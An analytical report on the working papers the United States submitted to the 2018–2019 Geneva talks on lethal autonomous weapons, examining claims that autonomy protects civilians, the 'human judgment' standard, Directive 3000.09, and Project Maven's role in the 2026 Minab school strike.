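# US working papers on autonomous weapons at the Geneva talks, 2018–2019: humanitarian benefits and human-machine interaction

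## The Geneva talks and the papers the United States submitted

Diplomats loosely use the term "lethal autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In 2018 and 2019 the United States submitted three working papers to the group that held the talks. A working paper sets out a delegation's views and is not binding. The United States argued in these papers that autonomy in weapons can spare civilians, that the right standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force rather than "human control" of the weapon, and that the existing law governing conduct in armed conflict is enough. Most governments call this law international humanitarian law (IHL), and American documents often call it the law of war.

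The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty concluded in Geneva in October 1980 and in force since December 1983. Most of its restrictions are in protocols annexed to it. Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, points out that the parties can add a protocol whenever a new kind of weapon worries them. They have five, on non-detectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of organisations that wants a ban on autonomous weapons, counted 125 parties to the convention as of March 2018, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

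After informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016. Any party could send a delegation, though the name suggests a small panel. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018), the campaign's coordinator, counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session. Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India chaired the first session in November 2017 and both sessions of 2018.

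The group's mandate, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), required it to adopt its report by consensus, so a single delegation could keep a sentence out of the conclusions or block a recommendation to negotiate a treaty. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating one. The report lists their proposal alongside a milder one for a political declaration and the view that no further legal measures were needed. It recommends ten more days of talks in 2019, but the group got seven.

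Consensus also shaped the vocabulary. In an annex written on his own responsibility, the chair reported that delegations generally treated human control as a core concept. The conclusions that the whole group adopted use "human control" only to describe what particular delegations had proposed. For points of agreement, they use "human responsibility" and "human-machine interface" instead. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, compiled speaker lists in *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The lists show that the Americans spoke ten times during the two days in August that delegations spent on the draft, but not which words they objected to.

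The 2018 agenda had four topics: how to characterise the weapons, the human element in the use of lethal force, possible military applications, and options for dealing with the risks. The second topic included "human-machine interaction", meaning how people and weapons share tasks from design to use. The 2019 agenda kept all four and added the technology's possible challenges to IHL. The American papers follow this agenda closely. In the first paper, the United States insisted that any discussion of options had to consider how the technology could protect civilians. The second paper covered human-machine interaction, and the third covered the new topic of IHL.

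By the time of the third paper, the delegation could also cite agreed text. One of the ten "possible guiding principles" in the 2018 report is that governments should consider using these technologies to uphold compliance with IHL. The report does not credit that wording to any delegation, but the United States quoted it in 2019 as a reason to discuss the benefits of autonomy.

### The papers and their dates

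The United States had already submitted two papers for the first session in November 2017, which makes five in all:

- *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), symbol CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.6, dated 10 November 2017, deals with the legal review of new weapons, their lawful use, and accountability when something goes wrong.
- *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.7, also dated 10 November 2017, argues against negotiating a definition and offers the Pentagon's own definitions for reference.
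- *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.4, dated 3 April 2018, gives examples of autonomous functions that might reduce civilian casualties.
- *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.4, dated 28 August 2018, presents Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons and objects to "human control" as a standard.
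- *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.5, dated 28 March 2019, applies the main rules on attacks to three ways of using autonomous functions.

The papers' first pages are the best source for their dates, because later official documents get some of them wrong. A footnote in *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (September 2020) dates the human-machine paper to 28 August 2019, which is a year too late. The United Nations listed the paper among the documents of the August 2018 session, and the United States cited it with the correct date in March 2019.

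The body of the 2019 paper mistakenly places the benefits paper at the August 2018 session. The benefits paper's heading gives the session of 9–13 April, and the United Nations lists it with the April documents. A footnote in the 2019 paper dates the benefits paper to 28 March 2018, six days before the date printed on it. Most likely, the delegation submitted the paper on 28 March and the UN issued it on 3 April.

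The two American papers of 2018 are easy to confuse because both symbols end in "2018/WP.4" and differ only in the digit after "GGE". The UN report renumbered the August documents to follow April's, so the August paper on human-machine interaction appears there as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.11. The online list kept by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, gives 8 April 2018 as the date of the August papers as well as the April ones.

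### What counts as autonomous, and which rules apply

In 2017, the United States offered the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a ...". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has already selected. A typical example is a homing missile fired at a particular radar.

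The two categories differ in whether a person or the weapon selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. The Phalanx, a gun system that shoots down incoming missiles and has been in service for decades, is therefore autonomous, while a missile with far more advanced software that is sent after one chosen tank is not. The policy behind the definition excludes mines, cyber operations and unarmed drones, although in 2019 the United States used anti-tank mines as a comparison to explain how an autonomous weapon could be lawful.

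The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors IHL, used a similar definition. Evans reports that it looked for autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Other participants described more futuristic systems. The chair's 2018 summary lists nine competing characterisations, including a system that understands higher-level intent and one that continues learning after launch. Depending on the definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades or have yet to be built.

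The United States told the group that it did not need to choose a legal definition. The delegation argued that a legal definition fixes the scope of a particular rule, and because the parties had not decided to write any rule, drafting a definition with a ban in view would be premature. The general law would apply to the weapons whatever anyone called them. The argument is coherent, but it was also convenient for a government that wanted no treaty, since nobody can draft a ban without first settling what it covers.

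In its 2019 paper, the United States set out three duties in that general law that come up throughout the dispute. Distinction means that forces may direct attacks against military objectives but not against civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires forces to take feasible steps to reduce the risk to civilians.

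One of the paper's examples shows how they fit together. A commander expects rocket fire on a base and switches on a system that will shoot down any rockets that arrive, without knowing whether or when they will.

- For distinction, the commander must intend to hit only rockets, and the system must be reliable enough at picking them out.
- For proportionality, the commander has to judge that the danger to people nearby is not excessive. Rounds that destroy themselves in flight if they miss make that easier.
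- For precaution, the commander might warn civilian air traffic and have someone monitor the system while it runs.

This is an easy case because a rocket in flight looks like few things civilians own and has nobody inside. The same three questions are much harder to answer when the target is a van in a town.

The United States interprets all three duties as falling on people. It had argued in 2017 that the law requires people to use a weapon in a discriminate and proportionate way, and does not require the weapon itself to determine whether its target is a military objective or whether the expected harm is excessive. Much of the later American argument depends on this interpretation, because it changes the question from whether a machine can obey the law to whether a commander can lawfully use that machine in a particular situation.

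### Who spoke for the United States

Each paper carries the line "Submitted by the United States" or "Submitted by the United States of America", and none lists an author. Robert Wood was the American ambassador for disarmament in Geneva at the time, but there is no evidence that he drafted the papers.

Wood was Permanent Representative to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body of 65 member states that negotiates disarmament treaties, from 2014 to 2021, a period that covers all five papers. The U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament's *Ambassador Robert Wood* dates his Senate confirmation to 15 July 2014, and the delegation's *The United States Supports the Full Inclusion of Women in Disarmament* dates his arrival to 13 August. UN Geneva (2021) reported his farewell remarks in September 2021, ahead of his retirement in October. A later biographical note by Fox News gives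 the same years and adds a second ambassadorial post at the UN from 2022 to 2025.

Wood addressed autonomous weapons early on, in a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York on 22 October 2014. In *69th UNGA First Committee Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, Wood (2014) welcomed the wide attendance at that May's informal meeting and supported further discussion within the CCW. He said it was "still too early to determine where these discussions might or should lead". He suggested that experts look at the policy, technical, legal and operational challenges of autonomy and at how states review new weapons, which could support a framework for addressing concerns. The passage is one paragraph in a speech that also covered the arms trade, landmines, small arms and shoulder-fired missiles. In it, he did not claim that autonomy protects civilians or object to "human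 control".

His name appears on little else about the subject. The U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament posted many of his speeches on its website, but the titles indexed under his name concern other matters, such as nuclear weapons, outer space and biological weapons. The delegation also posted American statements to the GGE there, but did not name a speaker for them in the index. When it described its duties, it mentioned its work on the biological weapons and nuclear non-proliferation treaties but not the CCW.

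Michael W. Meier usually spoke for the United States at these meetings in the early years. He gave the opening statements at the informal meetings of April 2015 (Meier 2015, *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*) and April 2016 (Meier 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*). He had also spoken at the CCW's annual meeting three weeks after Wood's speech in New York, where he mentioned that it was his tenth year of taking part.

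For 2018, Reaching Critical Will lists the American speakers only as "Mr." or "Ms.", so the man who opened for the United States on 9 April is not identified and could have been Wood. The official list of participants for 2019 (United Nations, 2019) names Josh Dorosin, a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, as head of the American delegation. His alternates were Charles Trumbull, another State Department lawyer, and Shawn Steene, a force planner at the Pentagon. Wood does not appear in the American entry, although Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland each put their ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in charge. The list does not prove who spoke, but it does show that the United States chose lawyers and defence officials to represent it.

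The papers and speeches also reused some of each other's wording, which suggests that the speakers read from a common text. The statement of 9 April 2018 warns against "hasty judgments" about emerging technologies in almost the same words as the 2017 paper on characteristics. A 2019 statement on the human element opens with a sentence from the August 2018 human-machine paper.

*Arms Control Today* printed an excerpt from the April statement below a summary of the ICRC's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), a paper for the same session. In the excerpt, the American speaker called IHL a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons, including those with autonomous functions, and stressed the legal review of new weapons. He added that autonomy could help armed forces apply the principles of distinction and proportionality. He also said that governments still lacked a common understanding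 of the weapons and that views of a new technology can change with experience. The United States therefore did "not support the negotiation of a political or legally binding document". Because the group worked by consensus, US opposition was enough to block both the treaty talks that some delegations wanted and the political declaration that France and Germany had suggested as a compromise.

The US position had hardened since 2014. That November, Meier (2014), in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, had called it premature to decide where the talks should end, much as Wood had. But he also suggested that the parties might adopt, by consensus and in time for their 2016 conference, a set of best practices drawn from how states review new weapons. In August 2018 the United States argued that trying to codify best practices for human-machine interaction was impractical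 because the technology could soon make them obsolete.

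## The US case that autonomy in weapons can protect civilians

In its April 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, the United States argued that what makes an army more effective often also protects civilians near its targets, which it called a "convergence between military effectiveness and humanitarian protection". Stray or excessive fire wastes ammunition and can wreck what the army is fighting for. In Iraq, for instance, American commanders tried to limit damage to infrastructure held by terrorist groups to make rebuilding easier. Armies therefore have their own reasons to want weapons that hit only their intended targets.

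The paper concluded that governments should encourage such innovation and not try to "stigmatize or ban" it. It compared weapons with cars and surgery, where the same technologies can already save lives. At its strongest, the argument is that if autonomy would spare some civilians, forbidding it would lead to deaths, so its opponents would have to show that a ban would prevent more deaths than it caused.

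Military and humanitarian interests converge when an army loses something by hitting the wrong target, as the United States did in Iraq. That convergence weakens when checking a target takes more time than commanders want to spend, and it disappears when an army attacks civilians on purpose. The paper also offers little evidence. It has no footnote for its statement that smart weapons "have been shown to reduce risks of harm to civilians", and it gives no casualty figures for its examples.

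### Five ways to reduce harm

The United States grouped its examples under five headings, beginning with weapons that make themselves harmless. A mine that destroys or disables itself stops threatening people once the fighting has moved on. Both the CCW's protocol on mines and a 1907 treaty on naval mines reflect this. Anti-aircraft guns often fire self-destructing shells, and US Army engineers have worked on a .50-calibre bullet that falls apart after a certain distance. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the period its commander intended should similarly stop or request operator input.

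The US delegation also argued that AI can make commanders more aware of civilians. Commanders sometimes kill civilians because they do not know that anyone is there, or because they mistake them for fighters. Drones record more video than analysts can watch, and the delegation cited Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects of interest in the footage. A commander who learns of a hospital near a target can include it in the proportionality assessment, put it off limits, or require a more senior officer's approval for the strike.

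Better estimates of a strike's effects can similarly help protect civilians. Planners already use software to predict damage to a target's surroundings, and it has cut the time needed for some estimates from hours or days to minutes. With a more accurate model, a planner might choose a different weapon, aim point or angle of attack that destroys the same target with less harm to nearby civilians.

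The longest list of examples concerns automated targeting. The best-known is the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War. American aircraft attacked it for seven years with hundreds of sorties and bombs before a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The delegation cited two weapons that were still in development: the Small Diameter Bomb II, which weighs about 200 pounds (90 kilograms) and uses radar and infrared sensors to find and classify targets, and the DAGR missile, designed to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target. The CBU-105 cluster bomb releases submunitions whose sensors search for tanks and armoured vehicles.

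Finally, the delegation argued that machines can reduce the need to shoot back at once. Soldiers under fire have little time to check who is around them. If a robot scouts ahead and meets an ambush, the unit behind it can wait before returning fire. A detector called Boomerang uses microphones to locate the source of gunfire in less than a second, which lowers the risk of firing at the wrong building. C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx gun, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, giving commanders time to consider a response.

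### What the examples support

These technologies have little in common beyond using sensors or computers, and most of them leave the choice of target to a person.

| Kind of technology | Examples in the 2018 paper | Who or what chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety devices | Self-destructing mines and shells; no-fire zones programmed into a gun mount | No change: the device limits where or how long the weapon is dangerous |
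| Precision guidance | Laser-guided bombs; the AMRAAM air-to-air missile; DAGR; a computerised rifle sight | A person |
| Decision support | Project Maven; damage estimates; Boomerang; scouting robots | A person, with better information |
| Defensive systems | C-RAM | The system, from among incoming rounds |
| Weapons that search for targets on the ground | CBU-105; Small Diameter Bomb II | The weapon, within an area a person has chosen |

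Only the last two rows come close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and the last may not meet it. If a crew drops a CBU-105 on a column of tanks it has already identified, the bomb is arguably semi-autonomous, because a person selected that group of targets. A laser-guided bomb is even further from the definition, because it follows the reflection of a laser that someone points at the target. The Thanh Hoa bridge example is therefore evidence of better aim, but not of whether a weapon can choose targets well.

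C-RAM chooses targets, but only among incoming rounds, which are an easy case. The Small Diameter Bomb II had no combat record to cite in 2018.

The CBU-105 is an awkward example. The delegation cited the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States has not joined, because the treaty recognises the value of submunitions that each seek a single target. But it exempts only weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, and the CBU-105 carries forty, so the treaty's members may not use it. The Saudi-led coalition dropped CBU-105s in Yemen in 2015, and investigators later found unexploded submunitions on the ground, a danger that self-destruction and self-deactivation were supposed to prevent.

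The delegation could fairly reply that its subject was "emerging technologies in the area of" autonomous weapons, which is broader than the weapons themselves, and that a loosely drafted ban could prohibit C-RAM or a missile that locks on after launch. That risk justifies careful drafting, but it is a weak reason to reject a ban on, for example, weapons that choose human targets, since nearly everything in the table would remain legal.

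In its 2019 paper, the United States argued more directly for weapons that choose their own targets, and also suggested benefits such as automatic logs for investigators. It described a hypothetical system that attacks enemy forces as they enter an area. It said such a system could be more discriminate than the lawful alternatives, a marked and monitored minefield or artillery fire, and that using it might even count as a precaution the law requires. This comparison is appropriate because commanders without a new weapon would usually use an old one. But the benefit depends on commanders using the system in place of mines and shells, and not in towns where they would otherwise have held their fire.

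### Project Maven in use

Maven allows a partial test of the 2018 argument, because the United States cited it as a way to notice civilians and has since used it in a large war. Its main product is now the Maven Smart System, a platform built around software from Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the platform combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. Computer vision draws a yellow box around each possible target. People review the boxes, compare the aircraft or weapons that the software proposes, and order the strike, so Maven is decision support rather than an autonomous weapon.

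Public figures show how much Maven speeds up targeting. According to CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before. The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026). CSIS maintains that this speed need not weaken judgment, but it offers no casualty data to support this.

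Figures on accuracy are older and less favourable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since. The percentages also combine missed targets, which are a military problem, with false identifications, such as a bus labelled as a tank, which endanger civilians. The rate of false identifications matters most for the American argument, and these figures do not give it.

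The record of actual strikes does not supply the missing evidence. In February 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped find targets for particular strikes. The statement followed attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, notes that the command listed operations centres and rocket launchers among the targets, while the Iraqi government said the strikes had also hit civilian sites.

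The 2018 paper does not address how speed complicates the humanitarian case. Total civilian harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. If software halved the harm per strike but made ten times as many strikes possible, total harm would be five times as high. Faster strikes might still save lives if they shortened the war, but the fighting in Iran was still going on nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators get very little time to check them. Used that way, the systems can make a military more efficient without making civilians safer.

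### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The death toll is uncertain. O'Connor says 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission put the toll at 157, including 123 children, and saw reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to the American television station KEYT.

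There is little dispute that the error began with the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images had for years shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground, and some American analysts had noticed them. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, takes this account from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry.

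Maven's part in the school strike is contested. In March 2026, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists. In this account, AI might have prevented the strike, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Bloomberg's sources gave a less favourable account in September, which Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarised as a cascade of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven's recommendations for the first day included the site, that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

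Both accounts can be true. People let the record go stale, the software passed it on quickly, and other people did not check it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that CNN's sources also said officials, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the targeting platform itself carried alerts. All of this comes from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. In none of these accounts did Maven order or launch the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

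Minab is therefore poor evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. It is much more relevant to two claims in the 2018 paper, that AI would make commanders more aware of civilians and that accurate weapons spare them. According to published accounts, the missiles hit the site on the target list. Guidance reduces the harm from weapons that miss, but it doesn't protect people in a building wrongly listed as a target.

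In 2019 the United States told the GGE that whether a commander may rely on a machine's assessment of a target depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the commander gives proper weight to other information, and how urgent the decision is. At Minab, the other information indicated that the target was a school. The target was also a fixed site that planners had probably listed long before, so there was time to check it again. On the reported facts, the strike fails at least the second part of this test. Human Rights Watch (2026) reached a similar legal conclusion, arguing that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

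The case does not refute the idea that software could protect civilians. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check target lists against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. The United States described something similar in 2018. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He warned that if AI only copies existing tasks, it can speed up the false assumptions that often cause civilian deaths. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection, where it may have seen a business opportunity.

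### The proposal for a catalogue

In its written commentary of 1 September 2020, the United States proposed that the GGE begin by cataloguing ways in which the technologies under discussion could reduce risks to civilians. Governments could then consult the examples when they reviewed new weapons, drew up strategies and planned operations. The suggested list repeats the five US headings from 2018 almost word for word. The main change is that it adds speed to precision and accuracy as benefits of automated targeting.

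The delegation repeated the proposal in a statement to the group, *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020), and asserted that past practice "demonstrates" that autonomy can make weapons more precise and reduce the risk to civilians. In another statement, *Possible options for addressing the humanitarian and international security challenges* (2020), it argued that taking the opportunities can be as important as minimising the risks.

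The United States also wanted the group to list risks and ways to reduce them, but separately from the benefits. The list of benefits would have contained examples of what the technologies could do. The proposal did not ask governments to report failure rates, civilian casualties or cases in which a system had made matters worse.

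## The US case for human judgment instead of human control

In August 2018 the United States told the GGE that the main issue in human-machine interaction is whether autonomous weapons do what their users intend. Commanders who mean to obey the law and spare civilians need weapons that carry out those intentions. The delegation therefore took two practical aims from Directive 3000.09, which were to reduce "unintended engagements" and to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

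An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target, such as an accidental attack on civilians or friendly troops. Even a strike on an authorised target can become unintended if circumstances change, such as when the two sides agree a ceasefire after the commander approves the attack but before the weapon strikes.

This reasoning works best when the commander is well informed. A weapon that accurately carries out a mistaken decision still hits the wrong building, as apparently happened at Minab.

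### Judgment without control, and control without judgment

The delegation called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The right level might depend on the weapon, the type of warfare, or even the function within a weapon, since computers do some tasks better than people. Sometimes less human involvement is better, as with the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Patriot air-defence system, which can all hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The delegation expected more such cases as the technology improved.

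The United States also distinguished judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the American standard requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

Two examples support the distinction between judgment and control. In the first, an operator controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little or no judgment, pressing a button by reflex to approve each strike it recommends. In the second, an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the system does what the pilot would want.

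The first illustration is a good argument against treating a human button-press as a safeguard, although supporters of "meaningful" human control could answer that pressing a button is not meaningful control. The second is less relevant to targeting. Almost every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground, so engineers can build that intention in beforehand. But a commander's intention about an unfamiliar vehicle depends on what the vehicle is, who is near it and what destroying it would achieve.

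The delegation openly acknowledged that the directive reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targets. It argued that even simple automation could be lawful if people restricted a weapon to an area that was itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, or to targets emitting signals that civilian objects rarely emit, such as military radar signals.

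### The safeguards, and why the United States rejected a control standard

The directive's safeguards cover a weapon's whole life, from design to use:

- Testers must assess the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and look for unexpected behaviour in complex environments.
- Operators must learn what the system can and cannot do, and commanders must use it consistently with its design, testing and approval.
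- The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Senior officials must review weapons that use autonomy in new ways, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Lawyers review the weapons too.

These requirements give "judgment" some practical meaning, because an operator who does not know what a weapon is doing cannot exercise much judgment over it. The delegation acknowledged that AI systems are often opaque to their operators and pointed to a Pentagon research project on explainable AI.

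The United States wanted other governments to exchange practices of this kind, guided by the general principles of the law of war, rather than adopt a standard of "human control". It argued that delegations understood the term differently, and that lessons about controlling one weapon might not apply to another. In its view, law of war treaties were meant to protect civilians, and control was only one means to that end, never a goal in itself.

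The delegation also argued that autonomy can increase control over force. A Javelin missile homes in on a target that a person has chosen, and a SMArt 155 artillery shell searches for a type of target programmed into it. Both let people decide when, where and how to use force without steering the weapon all the way to its target. But the person firing the shell may not know which vehicle it will find, so the shell involves less human choice than the missile.

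Some of these objections apply equally to the American standard. The meaning of "appropriate" judgment also varies between weapons, and governments could interpret it differently. The delegation feared that any new standard would soon be obsolete, yet the Pentagon's own standard was already six years old and is still in force. The United States could fairly reply that a directive is much easier to revise than a treaty.

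Its last argument, on accountability, was that machines are not moral agents, so people remain responsible for their decisions to use force, and a lack of manual control creates no "accountability gap". This settles who has the duty, but not whether anyone can be blamed when a system fails. A commander might reasonably trust a well-tested weapon that then unexpectedly attacks a bus. In 2019 the United States said that commanders must assess the available information in good faith and take due care to reduce harm to civilians. This commander may have done both, in which case the government could still owe compensation or an explanation but might have nobody to punish.

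### Three uses of autonomy under existing law

The March 2019 paper applies IHL to three ways of using autonomous functions. The United States stressed that the rules govern "attacks", and that switching on a weapon may not be an attack. It added that a military command can divide the duties among its members. For example, one officer might decide whether a warning is feasible, while a separate unit delivers it.

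In the simplest case, autonomy guides a weapon to a target that a person has already chosen. An operator identifies an enemy anti-aircraft missile system and fires at it. The missile compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library and steers itself to the target. The United States considers the legal analysis almost the same as for an unguided weapon. The operator may rely on the guidance to the extent that it works accurately and consistently. If the guidance made the missile incapable of distinguishing military from civilian targets, using the missile would be illegal. If the guidance works well, choosing the missile could count as a precaution to protect civilians.

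In the second case, a person decides with information from a machine. Radar that traces incoming shells back to the gun that fired them is an established example. The delegation thought a commander could reasonably rely on such a system during combat if it had a very low rate of false positives (civilian objects mistaken for military ones) and intelligence reports supported its assessment. If the system often made mistakes, the context contradicted its assessment, and there was time to check, the commander should seek more information before striking. The Minab strike appears to have failed this test of error rate, other evidence and urgency.

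The third case covers targets that the commander does not know about when activating the weapon, such as tanks that might cross a mined mountain pass or incoming rockets. The commander must make the same judgments about distinction, proportionality and precaution as with the rocket-defence system.

The last case is the hardest because the commander makes these judgments before knowing what the weapon will attack. A mountain pass that is empty in the morning may be full of refugees by evening. Monitoring can help, but the delegation proposed no maximum time or area for such weapons. It did warn of "unanticipated problems" if forces took a weapon developed for the first use and employed it for the third. The guidance software might be the same, but a person would no longer have picked out the target.

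The United States listed benefits beyond fewer civilian casualties. Weapons could keep logs and flag unusual uses for review, much as banks flag suspicious payments. They could also record where their munitions failed to explode, and software updates could make them better at avoiding civilians.

### When a low error rate is misleading

A low rate of false positives does not mean that most of a system's alarms are right.

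In an example with invented numbers, software examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are rocket launchers and 980 are lorries, tractors and other civilian vehicles. The software detects 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles. It therefore gives 19 correct alarms (0.95 × 20) and about 20 false ones (0.02 × 980 = 19.6). About half of its alarms are wrong, even though it correctly leaves 98 per cent of the civilian vehicles unflagged.

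The share of alarms that are wrong depends heavily on how common launchers are. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were launchers, the same software would give 190 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so about 8 per cent of alarms would be wrong. If only two were launchers, about nine in ten alarms would be wrong. A test on a range full of launchers could therefore give commanders far too much confidence in alarms from a town with hardly any launchers.

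This is why the American requirement to weigh other evidence is important. Suppose analysts check every alarm against a separate source with the same error rates. They would confirm about 18 of the 19 real launchers and fewer than one of the 20 false alarms. But the check has to be independent, because analysts who look at the same blurry image or assume that the software is probably right may repeat its mistakes.

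Automation bias is excessive trust in automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect computer aid for a simulated monitoring task. These participants did worse than those without the aid, missing events the computer failed to mention and following its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. The experiment shows that adding a human check to a good system does not guarantee a good result, though it does not show how often soldiers would make the same mistakes.

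In one military example, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In its August 2018 paper, the United States cited studies of Patriot accidents as evidence that better training and stricter adherence to procedures could prevent such mistakes. But the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that training had taught the operators to trust the system's software. Training can therefore cause or reduce over-reliance, depending on whether it teaches operators when to doubt the machine.

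Time pressure makes independent checking harder. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it. Such a system is likely to produce operators who approve strikes by reflex, like the one the United States described in 2018.

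People also make these mistakes without computers. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger leader, recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the decision in ground combat. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to cause errors.

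### Directive 3000.09 from 2012 to 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) on 21 November 2012. A few days later, Wittes (2012) reproduced its judgment requirement in the same words that the American delegation quoted in Geneva in 2018. The original directive would have expired in November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it, but the department removed the expiry date when it made administrative changes in May 2017.

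The United States reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 and kept the judgment requirement almost word for word. The new version added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a working group to support the senior reviews, and a requirement that weapons stay within the commander's intended area as well as the intended time. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying the judgment requirement in the revision.

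The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, head of the Pentagon office that handled the policy, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

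The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on both what they can do and how the Pentagon intends to use them. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons able to act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous because of policy alone. A change in their instructions could turn the first of the 2019 paper's cases into the third. The directive requires senior approval for such a change, so the safeguard depends on commanders recognising when they have made one.

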